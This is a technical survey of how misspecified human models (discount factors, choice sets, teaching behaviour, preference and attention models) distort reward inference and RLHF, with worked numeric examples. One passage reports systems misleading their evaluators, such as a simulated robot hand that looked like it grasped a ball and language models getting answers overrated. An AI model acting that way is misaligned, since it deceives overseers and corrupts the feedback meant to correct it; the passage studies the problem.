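*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares reward functions using the STARC distance (from "standardised reward comparison"), because a test with only two results can't distinguish a slight difference in ranking from a complete reversal. To calculate the distance, we use shaping and redistribution to make each reward function as small as possible, rescale both to length one, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies alike and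 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

The STARC distance between the two reward functions is the sine of half the angle between them, so a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by its own formula a right angle gives 0.71. The worst-case loss, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, is small if and only if the STARC distance is small.

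Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance used by Hong and colleagues because it can be small when two reward functions disagree completely and large when they agree. Suppose road A is worth 0.01 more than road B to a driver, and the machine infers that it is worth 0.01 less. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1. If A is worth 1 more and the machine infers that it is worth 2 more, the squared error is 1 and the STARC distance is 0.

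A human model counts as robust, within a distance ε, to a certain kind of person if it meets three conditions. Every reward function that explains such a person's behaviour under the model must lie within ε of that person's true reward function. The same must hold for people who fit the model exactly. The model must also be able to explain anything the first kind of person does.

By this standard the results are mostly bad. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in behaviour for any ε below 1. In a continuous model, such as a Boltzmann model, a small change in rewards makes only a small change in behaviour. In a Boltzmann model with β = 2, a driver who values A by 0.01 more than the alternative takes it on 50.5 percent of days, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it on 49.5 percent, so an error of one percentage point is enough to reverse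 the inferred preference.

Skalse and Abate accept that examples like this aren't very worrying by themselves, because they involve only reward functions very close to zero, which we may expect to be unlikely. Requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't avoid the theorem, since most of that size can come from shaping that doesn't affect behaviour. A builder could avoid it by excluding preferences too weak to affect behaviour noticeably and those so strong that choices become almost certain. But a driver who cares a lot and chooses carelessly, with a reward difference of 1 and a β of 0.02, also takes A on 50.5 percent of days, so behaviour close to chance doesn't prove that little is at stake.

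### A small error in the discount rate

A wrong discount factor is more troubling. Skalse and Abate explain why using a small environment with two routes to the same place. Suppose someone can go straight home from work, for a reward of 1, or stop at the gym first. The gym route gives one reward at the gym and another at home, one step later. The person's discount factor is 0.9.

| Reward at the gym | Reward at home afterwards | Value of the gym route with a factor of 0.9 | Value with a factor of 0.91 |
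|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| −9 | 11 | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| −90 | 101 | 0.9 | 1.91 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the three reward functions give exactly the same predicted behaviour because they differ only by potential shaping, and the person goes straight home a little more often than not. With a factor of 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels out, and the gym route becomes the better one in the last two rows. We can make the rewards in the table as extreme as we like, so any error in the discount factor, however small, can matter. With rewards of −90 and 101, a factor of 0.901 is enough to make the gym route better.

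Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing happens in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Two reward functions can produce the same behaviour with the person's discount factor but rank policies in almost opposite orders with another. A machine that observes this behaviour infers a single reward function, which must be a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of the two. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can therefore put the inferred reward function about 60 degrees from the true one.

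They prove the same for errors about how actions change the world. For example, on a slippery grid, a step to the right might land straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to each landing. Another assigns −1 to landing straight ahead and 2 to each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both assign the opposite values to steps to the left, so nobody can distinguish them by watching a person on this grid. On a grid without slipping, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

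A machine that plans in the environment where it learned, with the same wrong discount factor, will still recommend what the person does most often there. Its recommendations can go wrong when someone corrects the factor or uses the reward function in another environment. In their long paper of November 2024, Skalse and Abate show that this can happen even with a correct human model. Under the Boltzmann model, behaviour determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, but if the discount factor or the effects of actions change at all, two reward functions that fitted the behaviour equally well can be at the maximum distance of 1 from each other.

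By this measure, a wrong β is harmless if it is the same for every choice, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number and doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the long paper, Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error in the Boltzmann model that keeps the whole ranking correct. If we only need the best policy, the model also works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. These results assume unlimited data and no prior, so they don't cover β's effect on how quickly the evidence outweighs a prior.

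### How both can be right

Hong and colleagues tested short-sighted people and found small errors in the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate proved that any error about short-sightedness can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The gym example can produce either result, depending on which rewards are known in advance. Suppose the gym itself is known to be worth nothing to the person, and the machine has to infer only the reward for getting home afterwards. If the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the machine uses 0.91, it infers a reward of 0.989 instead of 1. When both rewards are unknown, −9 for the gym and 11 for getting home fit the behaviour as well as 0 and 1 do, and the data do not limit the error.

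In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, as in the case with one unknown, only the value of the goal was in doubt, so the machine couldn't move reward from late in a route to early in it. Their theorem also excludes cases where such a move is possible, because it assumes a unique best-fitting reward function. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

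Skalse and Abate's theorems describe worst cases. A human model can fail their test because of a single problematic pair of reward functions, even if it would work for nearly everyone. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest limiting the analysis to likely reward functions, such as simple ones. In the gym example, if rewards must lie between −2 and 2, the recommendation can change only if the discount factor is wrong by more than 0.05.

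A prior can have a similar effect. If each of the two gym rewards has a bell-curve prior centred on zero with variance 1, a change from 0.9 to 0.91 reverses the recommendation only if the reward for getting home is above 10, which this prior makes practically impossible. The harm from an error in the human model therefore depends partly on the prior over rewards, so an auditor can't judge the two separately. The amount of protection depends on how good the prior is. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about restricting the set of reward functions, which still has to contain the true one.

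### Mistakes that amount to a slightly different goal

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the ambiguity by letting the machine choose the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. In simulated mazes, this method needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. In another test, across 1,000 new environments, the worst-case loss was 0.13 for rewards learned in environments the machine chose and 0.24 for rewards learned in a single environment.

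An appendix to this November 2026 paper deals with people who don't quite fit the human model. It assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every available environment. The person might be slightly mistaken about the goal, for instance. Up to constant factors, the machine's loss is then at most

(a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (the person's own loss from the mistake)

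A small mistake therefore has a similarly small effect on the machine, though no number of demonstrations removes it. For a mistake in β, the upper bound on the loss in value grows with the square of the error, so the bound is four times as large for a 20 percent error as for a 10 percent error. Skalse and Abate count this error as harmless because they compare only how reward functions rank policies. Villin and colleagues count it as a loss because their measure of value also rewards randomness, and a wrong β makes the machine's policy too random or not random enough.

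The result requires a single nearby reward function that works everywhere, and often none exists when the human model has the wrong discount factor. Suppose getting home is worth 1 and nothing else matters. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 acts as if home were worth 0.9 when it is one step away and 0.81 when it is two steps away. A machine that ignores discounting would have to infer a different reward for getting home at each distance.

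An auditor can therefore have the same person do the task in two environments and check whether one reward function fits both. If none does, something in the human model or the list of features is wrong. A good fit is only weak reassurance, because a person who makes the same mistake about the goal in both environments will also produce a good fit. The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the machine has a correct model of how each environment works. Villin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people who matched the human model exactly.

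### Which assumptions to check first

The theorems give an auditor a rough order of priority. The table describes the effect of a small error when nothing limits the possible reward functions.

| Written assumption | What a small error can do |
|---|---|
| How actions change the world | Put the inferred reward function 60 degrees from the true one |
| The discount factor | The same |
| That people always act optimally | Lead to the wrong best policy, since this model tolerates no error at all |
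| The exact pattern of people's mistakes | Change the ranking of policies, but not the best one if people still take the best actions most often |
| A β that is the same for every choice | Nothing, as far as the ranking is concerned |

The discount factor deserves more attention. Papers on reward inference discuss β at length but often give the discount factor as a single number in the experimental set-up. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

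An auditor can't find these errors by checking how well the model predicts behaviour, because with unrestricted rewards a Boltzmann model fits the behaviour in one environment perfectly, whatever discount factor the builder specified. Theorem 3 of Hong and colleagues raises a similar problem, because its divergence compares the person with the model at the true reward, which the auditor doesn't know. For the driver who takes A on 82 percent of days, that divergence is 0.016. The fitted model, with its wrong θ of 0.76, predicts 82 percent exactly, so an auditor with only the trip data would measure a divergence of zero. To measure the divergence at the true reward, the auditor needs people whose rewards are known in advance, as in the Minecraft study.

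Without such people, the auditor can still rerun the inference with several plausible discount factors and check whether the recommended policy changes, both where the machine learned and where the company plans to use it. If the policy changes, the builder needs either better evidence about how people discount, or a narrower set of reward functions and a written reason for excluding the rest.

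## Measured effects of specific errors about people

Worst-case theorems do not establish how much damage an ordinary mistake about people does. Several groups have measured that damage by changing one assumption at a time. Most of the older studies, from 2019 to 2022, used small grid worlds, where the experimenter sets the true reward function and can measure how far the inferred one differs from it.

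### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) introduces mistakes about the choice set, the options from which a person chooses, with the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shopper buys an expensive pack in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller pack in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

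This is the same error as leaving the closed road off the machine's map, except that no map of the shop would reveal it.

Freedman and colleagues measured such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes through four grids containing lava and a goal. Each person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set. The robot made its inference twice, once with that set and once with a wrong one. The table shows the average reward lost by using the wrong set, over 24 cases. "Best option" means the best one in either set, and a negative loss is a gain.

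| Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real one | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the real one | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the real one | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. In the last row, one case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for about half the total.

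The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same thing from either set, any harm from mistaking set X for set Y equals the gain from mistaking Y for X. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is then exactly zero if both mistakes are equally likely. The mistakes still affect the robot's confidence, which tends to be too high when its set is too small and too low when its set is too large.

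The severe cases occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes were available. In one example, the person had only poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set. The table supports this, but the robot in the peanut example already had the larger set. The shopper's only option was the worst in the robot's set for someone who wants value. A large set also makes the error harder to detect. If a person does something outside the robot's set, the mistake is obvious and the robot can fall back on safe behaviour, but this can't happen when the set contains everything the person could do. To find the error, someone would have to ask shoppers which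 packs they saw. More purchase records are unlikely to help, given the 2026 proof that comparisons alone can't separate what people value from what they notice.

### Acting or teaching

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose their actions to inform it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call these people pedagogic, and call people who simply pursue the goal literal. They ask which assumption is safer if the robot can't tell the two apart.

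In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person uses each half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to one if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If it wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic, it can therefore become certain of something false. If it wrongly assumes the person is literal, it still favors the correct answer but is less sure than it could be.

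Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. A literal robot with a person who teaches never does worse than a robot that expects teaching with a literal person, who doesn't teach. This is because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person. If the person then starts teaching the literal robot, the result can only improve, as long as the teaching helps.

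They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costing two points. Some played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. The robot had to infer which colours were dangerous. As the theorem predicts, the robot that modelled people as teaching did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the second group, though that difference was not significant.

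Part of the explanation is that 30 percent of the teaching group behaved more like literal people. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed people were teaching fell to 90 percent, which was still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must therefore have also departed from the teaching model in other ways. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's 2026 block-stacking robot might have the same problem, since it also assumes people will signal.

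A check on predictions would have missed the problem, because the teaching model predicted the teaching group's actions better than the literal model did. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how better predictions can lead to worse inferences. Three observations come from people of one type and six from people of another. An accurate human model makes the observed actions four times as probable as an inaccurate one does. Yet with the accurate model, Bayes' rule gives the nine correct types a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the inaccurate model. (The paper's printed formula for the second figure contains one factor of two thirds too many.)

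This result occurs because the prior assigns the two types equal probability, though one supplies twice as many observations, and the error in the human model happens to compensate. Correcting only the prior lowers the joint probability from 0.148 to 0.128. Correcting only the human model lowers it to 0.125, and correcting both returns it to 0.148. An auditor who finds only one of the errors and has it fixed could therefore make the machine worse.

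### Biases that give information away

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that whether biased people are harder to learn from than rational ones depends on the machine's model of them. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the machine knew the person's bias exactly, seven of the eight could be more informative than rational behaviour, at the right strength and with enough data.

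One test involved a driver merging between two other cars, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the machine typically gave the true one a probability of 0.25, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, going off the road to overtake when the reward function gave speed enough weight, but this behavior raised the typical probability of the true reward function to 0.50.

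Noise in people's choices can help an observer infer their preferences for a similar reason. If road A is better than road B by either 1 or 2, a perfectly rational driver always takes A, so the driver's choices don't reveal the size of the difference. A Boltzmann driver with β = 1 takes A on 73 percent of days if the difference is 1 and 88 percent if it is 2.

Treating every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, by contrast, harmed the machine's inference far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases the machine would have done better to skip the inference and keep its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the machine then infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

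In many cases, a machine that assumed the right kind of human bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This fits Hong and colleagues' later finding that small errors in the human model did little harm in their experiments.

Chan and colleagues used no human subjects, because scoring an inference about real people requires knowing what those people want, and finding that out would require the assumptions they were testing. A builder can partly avoid this problem by paying participants to pursue known goals. If the machine's final probability for the known goal is lower than its prior, which is 0.25 when there are four equally likely goals, the human model is making the inference worse.

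### What people judge when they compare two clips

Many systems learn from people's judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better. The designer has to assume what people base these judgements on. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all recent work had assumed people judge clips by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip.

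Suppose a car loses one point for every move until it reaches its destination. One clip shows two moves towards the destination and the other shows two moves away from it. Both sums are −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones. Where chance plays no part,

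regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most that the car could still earn from that point. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the car has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. Under a Boltzmann model based on regret, 98 percent of people prefer the first clip.

The two assumptions also differ in what they allow a machine to learn. If we add two points to the reward for every move, the difference between the total rewards of two equally long clips stays the same, so comparisons based on partial return can't reveal the change. But each move now earns a point, so the best plan is to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function whose best policies are the correct ones.

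*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a model is trained on the assumption that they judge by partial return. The reward the model learns for a move then measures how far that move falls short of the best one. This can work well on the map used for training, but on a map with different roads, the model could penalise a turn that has become the right one.

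Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's answers better than partial return did, and later data support this. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), people learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared routes. In one group that received no instruction in how to compare them, partial return predicted 54 percent of the answers and regret predicted 69 percent. Checking the written assumption catches the error here because the experimenters had taught participants the rewards. The distinction between regret and partial return matters less for most language-model training, where people usually compare single answers rather than sequences of decisions.

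### Training people to fit the model

Chan and colleagues suggested training people to behave short-sightedly in demonstrations so that robots could learn more from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried something similar with comparisons, keeping the machine's model and trying to make people's answers fit it.

The experiments tested three ways to make people's answers fit a target preference model. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, which is only a proof of concept because it requires knowing the true rewards. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. The third changed only the question, replacing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with one that asked either which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judgements of partial return, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage judgements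 of regret. The table shows the percentage of answers that fit the target model without and with each change.

| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Train people to use it | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

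The effects were larger for partial return, which people followed less closely to begin with. Training in regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because those participants were tired, as they reported more difficulty focusing than those trained in partial return. The groups were small, and the figures exclude people who failed comprehension or attention checks (19 of 49 in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment).

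A better fit did not always lead to a better reward function. Three quarters of the answers from people trained in partial return fit the model, yet the rewards learned from those answers often led to poor driving. The likely reason is that few clips ended early at the destination. Without such clips, comparisons cannot resolve the ambiguity about adding points to every move. The results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons that included clips ending early.

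It is also less clear whose preference such an answer records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people turn their reward functions into answers. In the experiment, the game supplied the reward function, so the training could change little else. But participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. The partial-return group had been told not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to score more later, although that is a sensible reason to prefer a path.

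When people are trained to choose the route that has earned more so far, their answers may not show which route they would rather have. This does no harm if everyone who uses the data knows the rule, and a machine may even learn more from answers that follow a known rule. It becomes a problem when somebody reuses the data as a record of what people like. Testing whether the answers fit the written human model won't reveal this, because the builder trained people to answer as the model predicts. An auditor would also need to see the instructions and training materials.

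### Discounting answers that look biased

The other approach is to leave people as they are and change the model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ and the steepness k are settings (θ here is not a reward function). As D rises from well below the threshold to well above it, β falls from close to 1, where the comparison counts in full, to close to 0, where it hardly counts.

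The main test in this May 2026 paper covered 29 biases, and three quarters of the training labels marked the biased answer as the better one. The language model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time before training, about 1.8 percent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 percent after training with the adjusted β. When five in six labels favored the biased answer, the model trained with the adjusted β was still correct 53.5 percent of the time.

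No fixed β worked because changing it only rescales the difference in reward between the answers. If three of a question's four labels favour the biased answer, that answer gets the higher reward at any fixed β. If β can vary by label, the correct answer gets the higher reward once its label has more than three times the β of each biased one. The result therefore depends on how well the judge distinguishes correct labels from biased ones. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, and by at most one point for the four where it did little better than chance.

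The researchers constructed these biased labels, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles real annotators. They also set k and θ using data with known correct answers and calibrated the judge on about 20 labelled examples of each bias, so both steps relied on someone having already decided what counted as a mistake.

The paper raises the objection that it may be paternalistic for a language model to decide what people really prefer after they have said something else. It answers that it reinterprets people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. It adds that mental shortcuts may help people think quickly, but that a language model shouldn't inherit them and pass them on to users who may accept its answers with little questioning.

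This answer is convincing for errors of logic. In one experiment, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although a combination of two things can't be more likely than one of them alone. Many would probably accept the correction. The answer is less convincing for someone who takes a smaller reward today over a larger one later, since no experiment can show that this is a mistake. The method can also overrule the majority of labels, as when three in four favour one answer and the machine learns to prefer the other.

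An auditor could ask for the comparisons with the lowest β, show a sample to the people who made them, and explain the suspected bias. If many of those people stand by their answers, the judge is probably treating a preference as a mistake.

### What the evaluator thought had happened

People can also give misleading feedback because they misjudge what the machine did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. By 2024, researchers had found that language models could mislead people who lacked time or expertise into overrating answers and computer programs.

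Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose giving the credit to what the evaluator believed they saw. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". Let λ be the features that were really present, ε those that the evaluator believed were present, and R the value the evaluator puts on each. Then

feedback = ε·R, while the true value = λ·R

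Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 1 and a hand in front of the ball at 0, but mistakes the hand in front of the ball for a grasp and gives it a score of 1. A machine that doesn't account for the evaluator's beliefs learns to put its hand in front of the ball again, while one that accounts for the mistaken belief learns that grasping is worth 1.

This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If they think in every video that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball, their scores reveal only the combined value of grasping and lifting. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs cover every combination of features possible in the environment. The basic theory also assumes that we know the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, which they accept is unrealistic. They show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values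 and scores that the true one allows, and if its own beliefs leave no ambiguity. They suggest adapting large pretrained models for this purpose but report no experiments.

An evaluator's beliefs about behaviour are easier to check than most assumptions in a human model. Someone can ask the evaluator whether the hand was holding the ball and then look at the simulation. The evaluator can also confirm that they were approving of the grasp, so the charge of paternalism is weaker here. But somebody has to know which question to ask, and the raters who watched videos of the itch-scratching robot had no reason to think about the force it applied.

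## Testing the preference assumptions behind language models

Language models also learn from people's judgements. Usually, people read two answers to a question and pick the better one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict which answer people will pick. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

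The reward model assumes that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The penalty works like a prior over human preferences, although nobody wrote it as a claim about what people want.

### The starting model as a prior

Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. Write π for the trained model, π₀ for the starting model, r(x) for the score of answer x and τ for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

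E[r(x)] − τ · D(π‖π₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With some rearranging, this equals a constant minus τ times the divergence between π and

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore π*, which has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take several steps. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF-style methods in general in much the same way, as fitting one reward and then tilting the starting distribution by it.

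Suppose someone asks for the greatest thing ever, in one word. The starting model answers "love" 90 percent of the time and "freedom" 10 percent. The reward model scores "freedom" one point higher, which under the Bradley–Terry model means 73 percent of people prefer it. The trained model answers "freedom" only 23 percent of the time with τ at 1, and 86 percent of the time with τ at 0.25. If the starting model had given the two words equally often, the trained model would answer "freedom" 73 percent of the time with τ at 1.

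The starting model serves as a prior that assigns probabilities to answers, whereas the priors in Bayesian reward inference assign them to reward functions. The starting model's probabilities mostly reflect the text the developer trained it on. A survey of what people value can't show this prior to be false, because the prior doesn't describe people's values, but it still affects which values the finished model expresses.

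The Bayesian reading also has limits. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that it holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at the same divergence. An auditor who knows τ therefore can't just calculate the finished model from the formula. Korbak and colleagues add that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as τ. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in one set of experiments rose roughly with the square root of the divergence.

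The starting model has a second, less visible influence, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of openly available language models. They had each reward model score a long list of words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and models built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier comparison tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model scored a variant of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored a variant of "Love" highest.

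Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before anyone had trained them on preferences. They then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. The difference reappeared and was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of data. This is probably another case where the data don't bear on the question, since comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers may reveal little about whether people rank love above freedom. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but an outsider can run it on any reward model open to inspection.

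### What the Bradley–Terry model says about people

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions in the Bradley–Terry model. The first is that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is that a single number captures how good an answer is. The third is that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their numbers. The fourth is that comparisons are independent of each other and unaffected by who is judging.

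The last assumption looks doubtful. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators in two well-known projects agreed with each other only 68 and 72 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats this disagreement as noise around scores that everyone shares. But suppose one person ranks three answers C, A, B, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three B to C, and two out of three C to A, so no set of scores fits the group.

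*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this point with three people and three answers. It describes an alternative that learns the choice probabilities directly and then looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), several other replacements for the Bradley–Terry model still reduce each answer to one score when they make the final decision, and so keep the assumption of transitivity.

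*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone, however many are collected, can't identify the mixture of preferences among annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't restore the assumption of a single consistent preference ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices were significantly intransitive in every combination of model and data it tested, and that sampling noise couldn't explain this.

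### Attention that varies by question

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when everybody has the same values, because people notice some differences more easily than others. Xing's *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, from July 2026, describes each comparison by

ℓ = η + β·Δ

Here ℓ is the log-odds that people choose the first answer. Δ is how much better that answer is by the developer's intended standard, once someone has taken in everything relevant. β is the attention the comparison gets, and acts as a separate rationality parameter for each question. η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the one with the neater layout. Xing presents the form as motivated by, but not derived from, economic models of people for whom processing information takes effort.

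Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one gives a potentially fatal dose. The difference in value is 3, but few people check doses, so β is 0.1. About 57 percent of people then choose the safe answer. The same percentage would choose the better of two answers that differ in value by 0.3 if they judged with full attention (β = 1). A Bradley–Terry reward model treats both differences in value as small, although the first is ten times as large.

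Low attention also makes labels much less informative. When β is 1, a single label identifies the safe answer about 95 percent of the time. When β is 0.1, Xing's lower bound implies that any method needs at least 37 labels to be as reliable, even if β is known and there is no default tendency. Halving the attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

### A test that goes round in a circle

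If every answer has a score, the log-odds of A over B equal A's score minus B's. Adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A therefore gives zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Xing also proves the converse. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, all paths between two answers give the same total, so we can set one answer's score to zero and find every other score by adding up the log-odds along any path between the two.

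This requirement is stricter than transitivity. In Xing's example, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and there are no default tendencies. B and C might be two similar lists in which a mistake is easy to spot, while A is a long technical answer that is hard to compare with either.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
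| A or B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B or C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

Every majority is right, and the majorities are transitive. But the log-odds round the cycle are 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.5, so no scores fit. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway gets a compromise. When the log-odds are small, this is close to a least-squares fit. If C's score is fixed at zero and the developer asks about each pair equally often, the scores x for A and y for B satisfy

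2x − y = 0.2 and 2y − x = 0.4

The solution is x = 0.1 × 8/3, or about 0.27, and y = 0.1 × 10/3, or about 0.33. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and most people who compared the two said so. B gets the higher score because people can easily see that it beats C.

More labels in the same proportions won't correct this, but a different mix of questions can. In the same approximation, A ranks first if the developer asks about A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs. Which answer the reward model scores highest then depends on a sampling decision that nobody meant to express values.

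### The test on real votes

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing removed ties (31 percent) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest connected group, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The log-odds from real votes never sum to exactly zero around a cycle, so Xing tested whether they deviate by more than chance would produce. Xing divided the variation in the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the variation. In 2,000 simulations in which the Bradley–Terry model was true, it averaged 2.5 percent and exceeded 3.5 percent in only 5 percent of them. Under that model, the probability of a cyclic part of at least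 4.2 percent was 0.008.

The Bradley–Terry model is therefore false for these votes, but not by much. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise. The result also depends somewhat on the treatment of ties, since counting each tie as half a win for each side raises the probability to 0.06 on the same pairs.

The votes don't establish that attention is the cause, because they come from many people and questions, and mixing the votes of consistent people can produce cycles by itself. Xing reports that the estimated excess was largest for coding questions, where answers may need more attention, though that result wasn't statistically significant. There was no excess for mathematics, which seems to fit poorly with the attention explanation, since mathematical answers can be just as hard to check.

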